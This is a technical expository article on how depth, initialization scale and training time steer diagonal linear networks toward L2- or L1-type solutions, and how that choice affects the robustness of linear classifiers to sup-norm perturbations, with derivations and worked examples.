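# How depth and initialization scale in diagonal linear networks affect robustness to sup-norm perturbations

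## Sup-norm perturbations, margins and diagonal linear networks

A diagonal linear network is a machine-learning model that computes a linear function of its input but stores each weight of that function as a product, or a power, of trainable numbers. Theorists use it as a simplified model of deep learning because it can be analysed by hand and still shows an effect that matters in large networks. When many solutions fit the training data equally well, the details of training determine which one the network learns. The details considered here are the number of factors in each weight (the depth), the size of the trainable numbers at the start (the initialization scale) and the length of the training run.

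The choice of solution matters for adversarial robustness, a classifier's ability to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input to change that answer. If the alteration can change every coordinate by a small amount, a linear classifier's robustness is inversely proportional to its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Depth and initialization scale both influence that norm, so they should also influence robustness.

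### Linear classifiers and separable data

A linear classifier with weight vector w takes an input x with d coordinates, computes ⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and outputs the sign, +1 or −1. It classifies an input with label y correctly exactly when y⟨w,x⟩ is positive. A training set of n labelled inputs is linearly separable if some w classifies all of them correctly.

When d exceeds n, the data are usually easy to separate, but too many classifiers separate them. If the n inputs are linearly independent, then for any list of n outputs, some w produces it, so the data are separable whatever the labels. Adding to w a vector orthogonal to all n inputs leaves every training output unchanged but can make the L1 norm arbitrarily large. Such vectors form a space of at least d − n dimensions. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022), a survey, starts from this multiplicity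 of solutions to explain why some trained models generalize and others do not.

The usual training losses do not single out one separating direction for w. Let z = y⟨w,x⟩. The exponential loss on a point is exp(−z) and the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−z)), which are nearly equal for large z. Neither reaches zero at any finite w, but scaling up any separating w drives both towards zero. Training therefore pushes the norm of w to infinity, and the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction w approaches. A training method's tendency to approach one separating direction rather than another is its implicit bias.

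### The worst sup-norm perturbation

A sup-norm perturbation of radius ρ is a change δ to the input in which no coordinate moves by more than ρ. Its effect on a linear classifier is easy to work out, because the coordinates do not interact:

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w,x⟩ + Σ y w_j δ_j.

To make the sum as negative as possible, an attacker sets each δ_j to −ρ y sign(w_j). Each coordinate then contributes −ρ|w_j|, and the total becomes

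y⟨w,x⟩ − ρ‖w‖₁.

The worst perturbation of sup-norm size ρ is −ρ y sign(w), and the prediction does not change as long as ρ is below y⟨w,x⟩ / ‖w‖₁. The smallest value of this ratio over the training points is the sup-norm margin of w. Dividing by the L2 norm instead gives the Euclidean margin, which is the ordinary distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training point.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to argue that adversarial examples have a simple explanation. If the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the output by ρmd, which grows with the dimension d even though no coordinate moves by more than ρ. They tested the attack on a logistic regression that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with 1.6% error. At ρ = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1, the error rose to 99%. The sign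 attack is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the same radius increases the loss more.

The ratio |⟨w,x⟩| / ‖w‖₁ is the exact sup-norm distance from x to the decision boundary. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) constructs a perturbed input at twice this distance whose output is the negative of the original, and half that perturbation reaches the boundary. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, proved that no perturbation smaller than the ratio can change the predicted class. They also extended the guarantee to more than two classes by replacing w with the difference between two classes' weight vectors. Their radius applies to any input, including one the model has never seen, so it is a stronger guarantee than the sup-norm margin, which concerns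 only the training points.

### Maximal robustness as a minimum-norm problem

Nothing in the derivation is special to the sup norm except the last step. For a general norm ‖·‖ on perturbations, the most that a perturbation of size one can add to ⟨w,x⟩ is the dual norm of w,

‖w‖_* = the largest value of ⟨w,δ⟩ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

For any norm, the perturbation radius a linear classifier withstands is the smallest y⟨w,x⟩ divided by the dual norm of w. The dual norm is the L1 norm for sup-norm perturbations and the L2 norm for L2 perturbations.

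From here it is a short way to an equivalence that Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, took over from the 2009 book *Robust Optimization* by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski. On separable data, three problems have the same solutions up to rescaling:

- find the classifier that withstands the largest perturbation radius on all training points;
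- find the classifier with the largest margin, measured with the dual norm;
- find the w of smallest dual norm that satisfies y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1 on every training point.

The first two are the same by the calculation above. For the third, multiplying w by a positive constant changes neither its predictions nor its margin, so we can scale w until its smallest y⟨w,x⟩ equals 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖_*, so a larger margin means a smaller norm.

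For sup-norm perturbations, the most robust linear classifier is the one with the smallest L1 norm subject to y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1. We call this the L1 solution, and the classifier with the smallest L2 norm under the same constraint the L2 solution. The L1 problem is a linear program. Its solution may not be unique, but there is always one that puts weight on at most n of the d coordinates, which makes it sparse when n is much smaller than d.

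The equivalence applies only to training points. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, bounded the error on unseen inputs under sup-norm perturbations. If the true labelling rule uses few coordinates, a small L1 norm gives a better guarantee than a small L2 norm once the perturbations are large enough. If the rule uses nearly all coordinates and the inputs are sparse, a small L2 norm gives the better guarantee, even under perturbation.

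### Where gradient descent on w ends up

Suppose now that one trains w directly, by gradient descent on the logistic or exponential loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of w converges to that of the L2 solution. The theorem covers every separable dataset, every starting point and every sufficiently small step size. More exactly, after t steps

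w(t) = v log t + r(t),

where v is the L2 solution and the remainder r(t) grows no faster than log log t. For almost all datasets the remainder stays bounded.

The reason is the exponential tail of the loss. Each training point contributes to the gradient with a weight roughly proportional to exp(−y⟨w,x⟩), so as w grows, the points with the smallest y⟨w,x⟩ come to dominate. In the limit, w is a combination of these nearest points (the support vectors) with non-negative coefficients. Together with the constraint y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1, this is the optimality condition for the smallest L2 norm. The L2 norm comes from gradient descent, which measures step length in the Euclidean norm, rather than from the objective. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, instead converges with small steps to the largest L1 margin, which is the largest sup-norm margin. Faghri and colleagues concluded, and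 later confirmed by measurement, that the optimizer alone can determine which kind of attack a linear model resists best.

The theorem applies to classifiers without an intercept. If one adds an intercept in the usual way, as the weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, gradient descent penalizes that weight along with the rest and does not find the standard maximum-margin classifier. Convergence is also very slow. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving the error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from ten thousand to a hundred million.

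Later work has loosened the condition on the step size. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss still converges to the maximum-margin direction with any constant step size, even one at which the loss at first jumps up and down, given a mild non-degeneracy condition on the data. With the exponential loss, large steps can make training diverge. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that with step size 1/ε, gradient descent reaches a small loss ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). The best earlier bound for general dimension grew roughly as 1/√ε. The power depends on the margin and on the rank of the data, and the result holds only above a certain step size. Because it bounds the loss and not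 the direction of w, it does not improve on the slow logarithmic convergence of the margin.

### How far the L2 solution can fall short

Gradient descent on w thus maximizes the Euclidean margin, and against sup-norm perturbations one would rather have the other margin. How much does the mismatch cost? Let v be the L2 solution and s the L1 solution. Both have a smallest y⟨w,x⟩ of 1, so their sup-norm margins are 1/‖v‖₁ and 1/‖s‖₁, and it is enough to compare the norms:

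‖v‖₁ ≤ √d ‖v‖₂ ≤ √d ‖s‖₂ ≤ √d ‖s‖₁.

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because v has the smallest L2 norm of all admissible classifiers, including s, and the third holds because the L2 norm never exceeds the L1 norm. The sup-norm margin of the L2 solution is therefore at least 1/√d of the best possible.

The bound is a little pessimistic. *A Sharp Norm Inequality and Buzano's Inequality via Determinants* (Lara Benitez, 2026) gives a short proof that ‖v‖₁‖v‖∞ ≤ ½(1 + √d)‖v‖₂² for every vector v, where ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute coordinate, and that this constant is the best possible. Here v is the point of a convex set nearest to the origin, so ‖v‖₂² ≤ ⟨v,s⟩ ≤ ‖v‖∞‖s‖₁. Combining these inequalities gives ‖v‖₁/‖s‖₁ ≤ (1 + √d)/2. The true worst case is a little over half of √d in high dimension.

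A training set with a single point is enough to see all this, and it will serve as the running example. Take y = 1 and

x = (3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

The L2 solution is proportional to x and has sup-norm margin ‖x‖₂²/‖x‖₁ = 18/12 = 1.5. The L1 solution puts all its weight on the largest coordinate, so its sup-norm margin is that coordinate, 3. If an attacker subtracts 2 from every coordinate, x becomes (1, −1, …, −1). The L1 solution still classifies this point correctly because the first coordinate is positive. The L2 solution has weights in the ratio 3 : 1 : … : 1, so its score is proportional to 3 − 9 = −6 and it misclassifies the point.

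For a wider gap, take d = 100, with first coordinate 10 and the other 99 equal to 1.

| Input | Solution | Weights | L1 norm | Sup-norm margin | Euclidean margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 10, first coordinate 3 | L2 | 1/6, then 1/18 nine times | 0.667 | 1.5 | 4.24 |
| d = 10, first coordinate 3 | L1 | 1/3, then zeros | 0.333 | 3 | 3 |
| d = 100, first coordinate 10 | L2 | 10/199, then 1/199 ninety-nine times | 0.548 | 1.83 | 14.1 |
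| d = 100, first coordinate 10 | L1 | 1/10, then zeros | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |

The ratios of the sup-norm margins are 2 and about 5.48, close to the ceilings of 2.08 and 5.5, so these examples are near the worst case and should not be taken as typical. The single point that attains the ceiling is proportional to (1 + √d, 1, …, 1), with one large coordinate and many small ones whose sum is still large. The two margins are equal if all coordinates of x are equal or if only one is nonzero. The last column of the table shows that the L1 solution's larger sup-norm margin comes with a smaller Euclidean margin, which makes it more vulnerable to perturbations of bounded Euclidean norm.

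With a single training point x, every gradient is a multiple of x. If gradient descent starts from w = 0, w points along x after the first step and keeps that direction, so there is no slow logarithmic convergence and the sup-norm margin stays at 1.5.

### The diagonal linear network

To get a different answer out of gradient descent, one can leave the classifier, the data and the loss alone and change only how the model stores w. A diagonal linear network of depth D does this. In the form that Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, studied, it has two vectors of parameters, u₊ and u₋, each with d entries, and computes

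f(x) = ⟨u₊^D − u₋^D, x⟩,

with the powers taken entry by entry. Its effective weights are w = u₊^D − u₋^D. Training begins with every entry of u₊ and u₋ at the same positive value α, the initialization scale.

The name comes from viewing the model as a neural network with D layers and no nonlinearity between them. Each unit receives a signal from only one unit in the previous layer, rather than from all of them as in an ordinary network, so each layer's weight matrix is diagonal. Every layer multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, and the output is the sum of the resulting products. The weights can differ between layers, and *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the model that way, with the overall weight on coordinate j a product of separate factors. But if all layers start out equal, they stay equal throughout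 training, and the product becomes a power.

The second vector, u₋, is needed for two reasons. When D is even, u₊^D alone cannot produce a negative weight. The other reason, which Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) point out for depth 2 in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, concerns initialization. Starting at w = 0 is desirable because it favours no direction in advance. With u₊ alone, this requires u₊ = 0, where the derivative of u₊^D is also zero, so training would never move. With two equal vectors, the weights cancel to w = 0 at any α while the gradient remains nonzero. The scale α can therefore be chosen freely without changing the function the model computes at the start, though it has a considerable effect on the training that follows.

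The network can represent exactly the same classifiers as a linear model. To obtain any target w, we can set each entry of u₊ to the D-th root of w_j where w_j is positive and to zero elsewhere, and do the same in u₋ with the absolute values of the negative weights. Then u₊^D − u₋^D = w. Conversely, every setting of the parameters gives some w. Depth therefore doesn't change the set of available classifiers, the loss or sup-norm margin of each one, or the best margin the data allow. In the ten-dimensional example, a plain linear model and a network of depth 5 can both represent the classifier with margin 3, so any difference in their robustness after training must come from the training itself.

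Training does differ, because many parameter settings give the same w and the weights move at different speeds under each. Adding the same amount to u₊^D and u₋^D leaves w unchanged, but by the chain rule a weight's speed depends on the sizes of its two parameters. At D = 1 this dependence disappears, and the model trains like an ordinary linear classifier. From D = 2 on, a weight with large parameters moves faster than one with small parameters under the same gradient, so coordinates that have already grown have an advantage over the rest.

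The diagonal structure, not depth alone, pushes training towards sparse weights, and how strongly it does so depends on α. Vardi reports that in a fully connected linear network, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps) converges to the largest Euclidean margin at any depth, provided the loss goes to zero.

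## How initialization scale selects a norm when training reaches zero error

At depth 2, a short calculation shows exactly how α affects training. It holds for any differentiable loss L(w) that depends only on the effective weights. Let g_i = −∂L/∂w_i be the negative gradient for weight i. Gradient flow on an ordinary linear model changes each weight at the rate g_i. On the diagonal network it changes u₊ and u₋ instead, and by the chain rule each coordinate obeys

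du₊/dt = 2u₊g, du₋/dt = −2u₋g.

One parameter grows at the same relative rate at which the other shrinks, so their product never changes. Both start at α, and therefore u₊u₋ = α² throughout training. The effective weight w = u₊² − u₋² changes at the rate

dw/dt = 4(u₊² + u₋²)g.

Since (u₊² + u₋²)² = (u₊² − u₋²)² + 4(u₊u₋)² = w² + 4α⁴, this becomes

dw_i/dt = 4√(w_i² + 4α⁴) · g_i.

The parameters no longer appear. Each weight follows its negative gradient, as in a linear model, but at a speed that depends on the weight's size and on α.

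When α² is much larger than any weight needed to fit the data, the speed factor is close to 8α² for every weight. The network therefore trains like a linear model, but faster, and converges to the solution with the smallest L2 norm. This is the kernel regime, in which the model behaves like its linearization at initialization.

If α² is tiny, the factor is about 4|w_i| once a weight has moved away from zero. A weight of 0.1 then moves ten times as fast as a weight of 0.01 under the same gradient, and a weight under a steady gradient grows exponentially. Small differences between weights therefore become large, and the solution comes out sparse. This is the rich regime, in which the parameters move far relative to their initial values.

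Whether α counts as large or small depends on the data, because only the ratio of w_i to α² matters. Multiplying all regression targets by 100 has the same effect on the direction of the solution as dividing α by 10.

### Mirror flow and the penalty it minimizes

Dividing the equation for w_i by the square root puts it in a more useful form:

d/dt arcsinh(w_i / 2α²) = 4g_i.

Here arcsinh is the inverse of the hyperbolic sine, sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2. It is close to z when z is small and close to log(2z) when z is large. The negative gradient therefore drives a transformed copy of the weights, and the weights themselves follow. Optimization theory calls such a process a mirror flow. Its potential is the function whose gradient gives the transformed weights, in this case

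φ(w) = Σ [w_i arcsinh(w_i/2α²) − √(w_i² + 4α⁴)].

Ghai, Hazan and Singer (2019) introduced this function as the hyperbolic entropy in *Exponentiated Gradient Meets Gradient Descent*. They wanted an update rule between gradient descent, which adds a term to each weight, and multiplicative methods, which rescale each weight by a factor. The function gives such a rule because its second derivative is 1/√(w_i² + 4α⁴). When |w_i| is well below 2α², this is nearly constant, as it is for the squared L2 norm. When |w_i| is well above 2α², it is nearly 1/|w_i|, as it is for the ordinary entropy behind multiplicative methods. The crossover point is a free parameter in their algorithm, but in the diagonal network it is set by the initialization.

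The mirror form also lets us work out where training ends. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues, 2021) gives the argument in general terms. Under the squared loss, each training point contributes to g its input multiplied by its current error, so g is always a linear combination of the n training inputs, and so is its sum over time. Since w starts at zero, where arcsinh is also zero, the vector with entries arcsinh(w_i/2α²) is such a combination throughout training.

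Let Q be a penalty whose gradient has exactly these entries. The w that minimizes Q among all exact fits to the data must satisfy Lagrange's condition, which requires the gradient of Q to be a linear combination of the training inputs. Because Q is strictly convex, only one exact fit satisfies this condition. The weights satisfy it throughout training, so once the error reaches zero, w must be the minimizer.

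Woodworth and colleagues proved the depth-2 theorem in 2020. If gradient flow on the squared loss reaches zero error, it has found the exact fit that minimizes

Q(w) = α² Σ q(w_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Q is the hyperbolic entropy, up to a constant. The theorem assumes that the error reaches zero. Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, note that the mirror form makes it possible to prove convergence to a global minimum of the loss using convex optimization tools. At depth 2, the assumption therefore holds whenever an exact fit exists.

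Q changes from one norm to the other because of how its derivative with respect to weight i, arcsinh(w_i/2α²), varies with the size of the weight. When the weights are small compared with α², the derivative grows in proportion to the weight, so Q is close to Σ w_i²/(4α²), a multiple of the squared L2 norm. Minimizing Q then favors spreading weight over many coordinates rather than concentrating it in one.

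When the weights are large compared with α², the price rises only logarithmically. At α = 0.01 it is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.1 and 8.0 for a weight three times as large. With nearly equal prices, spreading has little advantage, and what counts is the total absolute weight. In a formula,

Q(w) ≈ log(1/α²)·‖w‖₁ + Σ |w_i|(log|w_i| − 1),

and only the first term grows as α shrinks.

The logarithm grows slowly, so Q resembles the L1 norm for all vectors at once only when α is extremely small. The minimizer of Q can approach the smallest-L1 fit much faster. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) proves that the rate is a power of α, with an exponent that depends on the data. At depths above 2, the two limits are the same as at depth 2, but the transition between them differs.

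Distance travelled in parameter space does not fully explain which exact fit gradient flow selects in the diagonal network. In an ordinary linear model, gradient flow finds the exact fit whose parameters lie closest to their starting values. Woodworth and colleagues derived the penalty that this rule would imply for the diagonal network. It has the same L2 and L1 limits as Q but differs from Q in between, and it approaches the L1 norm at a polynomial rate in α, whereas Q does so only logarithmically.

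### Sup-norm sensitivity in regression

The sup-norm margin is a quantity for classifiers, and the theorem concerns a loss used mostly for regression. The L1 norm has the same role in both. As before, a perturbation of radius ρ moves the prediction by at most ρ‖w‖₁, and here the attacker chooses the direction that adds to the existing error. The worst squared error on a point with target y is therefore

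(|y − ⟨w,x⟩| + ρ‖w‖₁)².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) builds its analysis on this formula. If w fits the training data exactly, the first term vanishes and the worst squared error on every training point is ρ²‖w‖₁². The exact fit with the smallest L1 norm is therefore the least sensitive at every radius.

They also compared the smallest-L1 fit with weights that do not fit the training data exactly. The smallest-L1 fit minimizes the average worst-case error over all w as long as ρ does not exceed a threshold that depends on the data. Above the threshold, giving up some accuracy on the training data in exchange for smaller weights lowers this error.

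One can also train a classifier with the squared loss, using the labels +1 and −1 as targets. An exact fit then has y⟨w,x⟩ = 1 on every training point, so its sup-norm margin is 1/‖w‖₁. A smaller α brings this margin closer to the largest that any exact fit can achieve. That may still be smaller than the largest margin of any linear classifier on the same data, because maximizing the margin only requires y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1 on each training point.

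A two-point example shows the difference. Let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (2, 1), both labelled +1. The classifier w = (1, 0) gives them scores of 1 and 2 and has sup-norm margin 1, the largest possible. The only exact fit is w = (1, −1), which has L1 norm 2 and margin 1/2. Its negative weight on the second coordinate serves only to lower the second score from 2 to 1. If training runs until the error is zero, it reaches this fit for any choice of α.

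### One training point at different initialization scales

With a single training point the conflict disappears, since the most robust classifier can always be scaled to give a score of exactly 1. Take the running example again, x = (3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), with target 1. Every gradient is a multiple of x, so the transformed weights are too, and

w_i = 2α² sinh(s·x_i)

for a single number s. Training ends when the prediction equals the target, and the condition Σ x_i w_i = 1 fixes s. The table gives the solution for four values of α. The last column repeats the calculation for the hundred-dimensional example.

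| α | First weight | Each other weight | L1 norm | Sup-norm margin | Sup-norm margin, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.0555 | 0.666 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.0261 | 0.490 | 2.04 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.329 | 0.0015 | 0.342 | 2.92 | 8.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.333 | 0.00007 | 0.334 | 3.00 | 9.97 |

At α = 1 the margin matches that of the L2 solution to two decimals, and at α = 0.001 it is almost that of the L1 solution. The rows differ only in the starting value of the parameters. Reducing α from 1 to 0.001 doubles the margin in 10 dimensions and increases it more than fivefold in 100 dimensions.

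When α is large, s is small and sinh is nearly linear, so the weights keep the proportions of x, and the first weight is three times as large as the others. When α is small, s has to be large to bring the prediction up to 1, and sinh is then close to an exponential, so the first weight is about 10 times as large as the others at α = 0.1 and about 220 times as large at α = 0.01.

The parameters also show the change of regime. At α = 1, the first entry of u₊ moves only from 1 to 1.04 during training, so a linearization describes the network well. At α = 0.01, it grows from 0.01 to 0.57, while the corresponding entry of u₋ shrinks to less than 0.0002.

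The margin is below its best value of 3 because some weight remains on the nine small coordinates. Once α is small, this weight shrinks roughly in proportion to α^(4/3), matching the rate of Matt and Stöger. In the hundred-dimensional example, each small weight at α = 0.01 is about a tenth as large as in the ten-dimensional one, but there are 99 of them, and together they still reduce the achievable margin by more than a tenth. A value of α that is small enough for one dataset may therefore be much too large for another.

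The example also illustrates the threshold found by Ribeiro and colleagues, which is ρ = 3 here. The L1 solution has a worst-case error of ρ/3, while w = 0 has an error of 1 under any perturbation, so w = 0 does better when ρ is above 3.

### Features enter one at a time

Small initialization has a price in training time. A network with a tiny α starts close to w = 0, where the speed factor is only 8α², and for a while nothing visible happens. How long this lasts follows from the mirror form. Let G_i be the sum over time of g_i, so that

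w_i = 2α² sinh(4G_i).

For w_i to reach ordinary size, 4|G_i| must be about log(1/α²), so |G_i| must be about ½log(1/α). Below this threshold the weight is negligible; at half the threshold, for example, it is only about α.

Let τ therefore be time in units of ½log(1/α), and let G_i now stand for the sum of g_i over τ. In the limit of small α, every G_i stays between −1 and +1, and a weight can be positive only while its G_i equals +1 and negative only while its G_i equals −1. The weights stay at zero until the first G_i reaches +1 or −1. This G_i belongs to the feature with the largest initial |g_i|, which is the feature most strongly correlated with the targets. Its weight then jumps to the value that minimizes the loss with that feature alone, and stays there while the other G_i change, until another one reaches +1 or −1 and the weights jump again.

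Pesme and Flammarion proved in 2023 that, for the squared loss at depth 2, the weights converge to this step-by-step process as α goes to zero. Each resting place before the last is a saddle point of the loss in the parameters, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall if more coordinates became active. The loss strictly decreases with every jump, and the final resting place is the solution with the smallest L1 norm. The proof requires only that the inputs be in general position, which holds with probability one for data drawn from a continuous distribution.

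If the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and a sparse, well-separated set of true weights generated the targets, features enter the model in decreasing order of |w*|, where w* is the feature's true weight. Each enters at a time of about 1/|w*| and then stays.

With correlated inputs, features can also switch off. In a two-dimensional example from Pesme and Flammarion, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6) and finally to (−0.2, 2). The first weight initially takes the wrong sign because the first feature stands in for the second. It cannot change directly from positive to negative because its G_i must move continuously from +1 to −1, and the weight must be zero during that time. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues extended the step-by-step description to deeper diagonal networks and to a wider class of two-layer ones.

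In the two-point classification example with the loss ½Σ(⟨w,x⟩ − y)², the initial negative gradient is (3, 1), so the first coordinate reaches its threshold at τ = 1/3. The weights then jump to (0.6, 0), the best fit using only the first feature, which gives the two points scores of 0.6 and 1.2. The second weight must become negative to reduce the remaining error, but its G_i is +1/3 at this point and falls at a rate of only 0.2, so it does not reach −1 until τ = 7. The weights then jump to the exact fit (1, −1).

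During the long plateau before the last jump, which lasts from about t = 0.8 to t = 16 at α = 0.01, the classifier has a sup-norm margin of 1, the largest possible. After the jump, the training error is zero and the margin is 1/2. Stopping training during the plateau would therefore make the classifier twice as robust as training it to an exact fit.

The waiting times grow only logarithmically as α shrinks. In the running example the single jump comes at τ = 1/3, so dividing α by ten delays it by about 0.4 units of ordinary time, however small α already is.

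Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, found that a small α also slows training after this delay. They studied regression with random inputs in the limit where the number of data points and the number of dimensions grow in proportion. They used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces the many interacting weights with a single random weight that has the same statistics. For small α, they recovered the initial plateau and the descent at times of order log(1/α). They found that the loss then approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate that is lower for smaller α.

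The derivation is not rigorous for the network itself, and its basic equations are justified only for a variant with truncated parameters. Experiments support its predictions. In simulations with 500 dimensions, 250 training points and about 10% of the true weights nonzero, a smaller α gave lower test error and slower convergence. On gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features, the test errors again matched the theory. The measured convergence rates did not match the theory exactly, but they also fell as α decreased.

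### Stopping time and the lasso path

Stopping time plays a role similar to regularization strength in classical statistics. The lasso, a regression method, minimizes L(w) + λ‖w‖₁. When λ is large, its solution is w = 0. As λ decreases, weights become nonzero and the L1 norm grows. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the fit with the smallest L1 norm. The solutions for all λ form the lasso path.

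The lasso path and training from a small α both start at zero and end at the smallest-L1 fit, but the lasso path is continuous, whereas the network's weights jump. Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, showed that in the limit of small α, the average of the weights up to time τ solves the lasso problem with λ = 1/τ. Over a single training run, this average therefore passes through the lasso solutions for every regularization strength, from strong to weak.

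The average appears because the gradient of the squared loss is a linear function of w plus a constant, so the negative gradients up to time τ sum to τ times the negative gradient at the average weights. By the threshold rules, this sum is +1 or −1 on the active coordinates and between these values on the others. The negative gradient at the average is therefore ±1/τ on the active coordinates and at most 1/τ in size elsewhere. This is the optimality condition for the lasso with λ = 1/τ, except that the signs are those of the current weights instead of the average weights. The two agree as long as no feature switches off after it has entered.

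For this reason, Berthier's exact theorem requires data for which each coordinate of the lasso solution, multiplied by τ, moves in only one direction as τ grows. Otherwise the average is only approximately optimal, with an error that depends on how badly the data violate this condition. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems with three points in four dimensions. In the examples that Berthier plotted, the average came within 4% of the optimal lasso objective even where the condition failed, and about ten times closer where it held.

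The running example satisfies the condition. The first weight jumps from 0 to 1/3 at time 1/3, so for τ ≥ 1/3 its average over [0, τ] is (1/3)(1 − 1/(3τ)). Minimizing ½(3w − 1)² + w/τ gives the same expression.

Stopping earlier thus gives a smaller L1 norm, but not always a larger margin. In the running example, the average weights have only one active coordinate after the jump, so stopping early shrinks them without changing their direction, and the margin stays at 3. In the two-point example, early stopping helps because it keeps the second feature out of the classifier altogether. The stopping time affects a classifier's robustness only by changing the relative sizes of the weights.

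With weight decay, a penalty λ(‖u₊‖² + ‖u₋‖²) on the parameters, training converges to a lasso solution that does not depend on the initialization scale α. For a given effective weight w_i, the penalty is smallest when one of its two parameters is zero, where it equals λ|w_i|, so weight decay acts as an L1 penalty on the effective weights.

The initialization still determines how long this takes. Nishiyama and Imaizumi found that a network with a large α first fits the data with an L2-type solution, as it would without the penalty. It switches to the sparse solution, rather abruptly, only after a time proportional to log(α)/λ. With a large α and a weak penalty, the network can therefore stay near zero training error for a long time with roughly the sup-norm margin of the L2 solution, and gain robustness only later. Someone watching only the training loss would see no reason to continue that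 long.

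## Initialization scale against training time in classification

In regression, the targets limit how large the weights become, so α determines the ratio of w_i to α². In classification, the exponential and logistic losses never reach zero, so the weights keep growing throughout training and eventually exceed α², however large it is. Reducing the loss to ε requires the smallest y⟨w,x⟩ to grow to about log(1/ε). Training a classifier for longer is therefore like increasing the targets in regression or decreasing α.

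Robustness depends on two settings, the initialization scale α and the final training loss ε. Training accuracy here means log(1/ε), which grows in proportion to the number of zeros in the loss, from about 23 at a loss of 10^-10 to about 230 at 10^-100.

### The order of the limits

When α and training time are both very large, the outcome depends on which grows faster. A 2019 theorem of Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, which Moroshko and colleagues restate for the exponential loss, shows that as α grows with training time fixed, the network's outputs approach those of its linearization throughout that time. The linearized model is an ordinary linear classifier, so it approaches the L2 solution. With the squared loss, the approximation holds for all times at once because the weights converge. With the exponential loss, it holds only up to a fixed time, and for any given α it eventually fails.

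If α is fixed and training continues indefinitely, the network reaches a different solution. Lyu and Li proved in 2020 that if gradient flow drives the loss to zero, the parameters can converge in direction only to a stationary point of the problem of minimizing ‖u₊‖² + ‖u₋‖² subject to y f(x) ≥ 1 on every training point. At depth 2, the smallest sum of squares that produces a given w is ‖w‖₁, so the global solution is the L1 solution, which does not depend on α.

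However, a stationary point may not be the global solution. In the running example, x = (3, 1, …, 1), the classifier with all its weight on the second coordinate is also stationary, because a parameter at zero receives no gradient. Lyu and Li's theorem does not rule out this classifier, whose sup-norm margin is 1, compared with 3 for the L1 solution.

### The horizon function

Pesme, Dragomir and Flammarion (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow on Separable Data*, closed this gap at depth 2 by analyzing the mirror flow of the effective weights, whose potential is again the hyperbolic entropy φ. Because the weights diverge, only the shape of φ far from the origin can affect their final direction.

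To isolate that shape, one rescales the region where φ(w) ≤ c to unit size and lets c grow. If the rescaled regions approach a limiting shape, the horizon function φ_∞ is the norm whose unit ball is this shape, or an asymmetric norm if the potential treats w and −w differently. For the hyperbolic entropy, the rescaled regions are nearly round when c is small. As c grows, they develop corners on the coordinate axes and approach the unit ball of the L1 norm.

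Pesme and colleagues give a formula for potentials that add up the same even function φ₁ over all coordinates, with φ₁(0) = 0. Up to a constant factor,

φ_∞(w) = lim η · φ₁⁻¹(φ(w/η)) as η → 0.

Far from the origin, each coordinate adds about |w_i| log(|w_i|/α²) to the hyperbolic entropy. At w/η with tiny η, log(1/η) dominates the rest of the logarithm, so φ(w/η) is close to (‖w‖₁/η) log(1/η). The one-variable function φ₁ takes this value at about ‖w‖₁/η, and multiplying that argument by η gives ‖w‖₁. The initialization scale α drops out because it appears only inside the logarithm, where 1/η is far larger.

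They prove that the direction of w converges to that of the classifier with the smallest φ_∞ among those with y⟨w,x⟩ ≥ 1 on every training point, if that classifier is unique. For a depth-2 diagonal network, this is the minimum-L1-norm classifier for any α, and it is unique when the inputs are in general position.

In a mirror flow, the gradient of φ at the current weights equals the sum of the training points' contributions so far. In their proof, Pesme and colleagues speed up time so that these contributions add up at a constant total rate, then divide the gradient by the elapsed time to get the average contribution over the whole run. As in plain gradient descent, the support vectors come to dominate as w grows, and the other points' early contributions shrink as a share of the average. The limit of this average satisfies the optimality condition for the smallest φ_∞.

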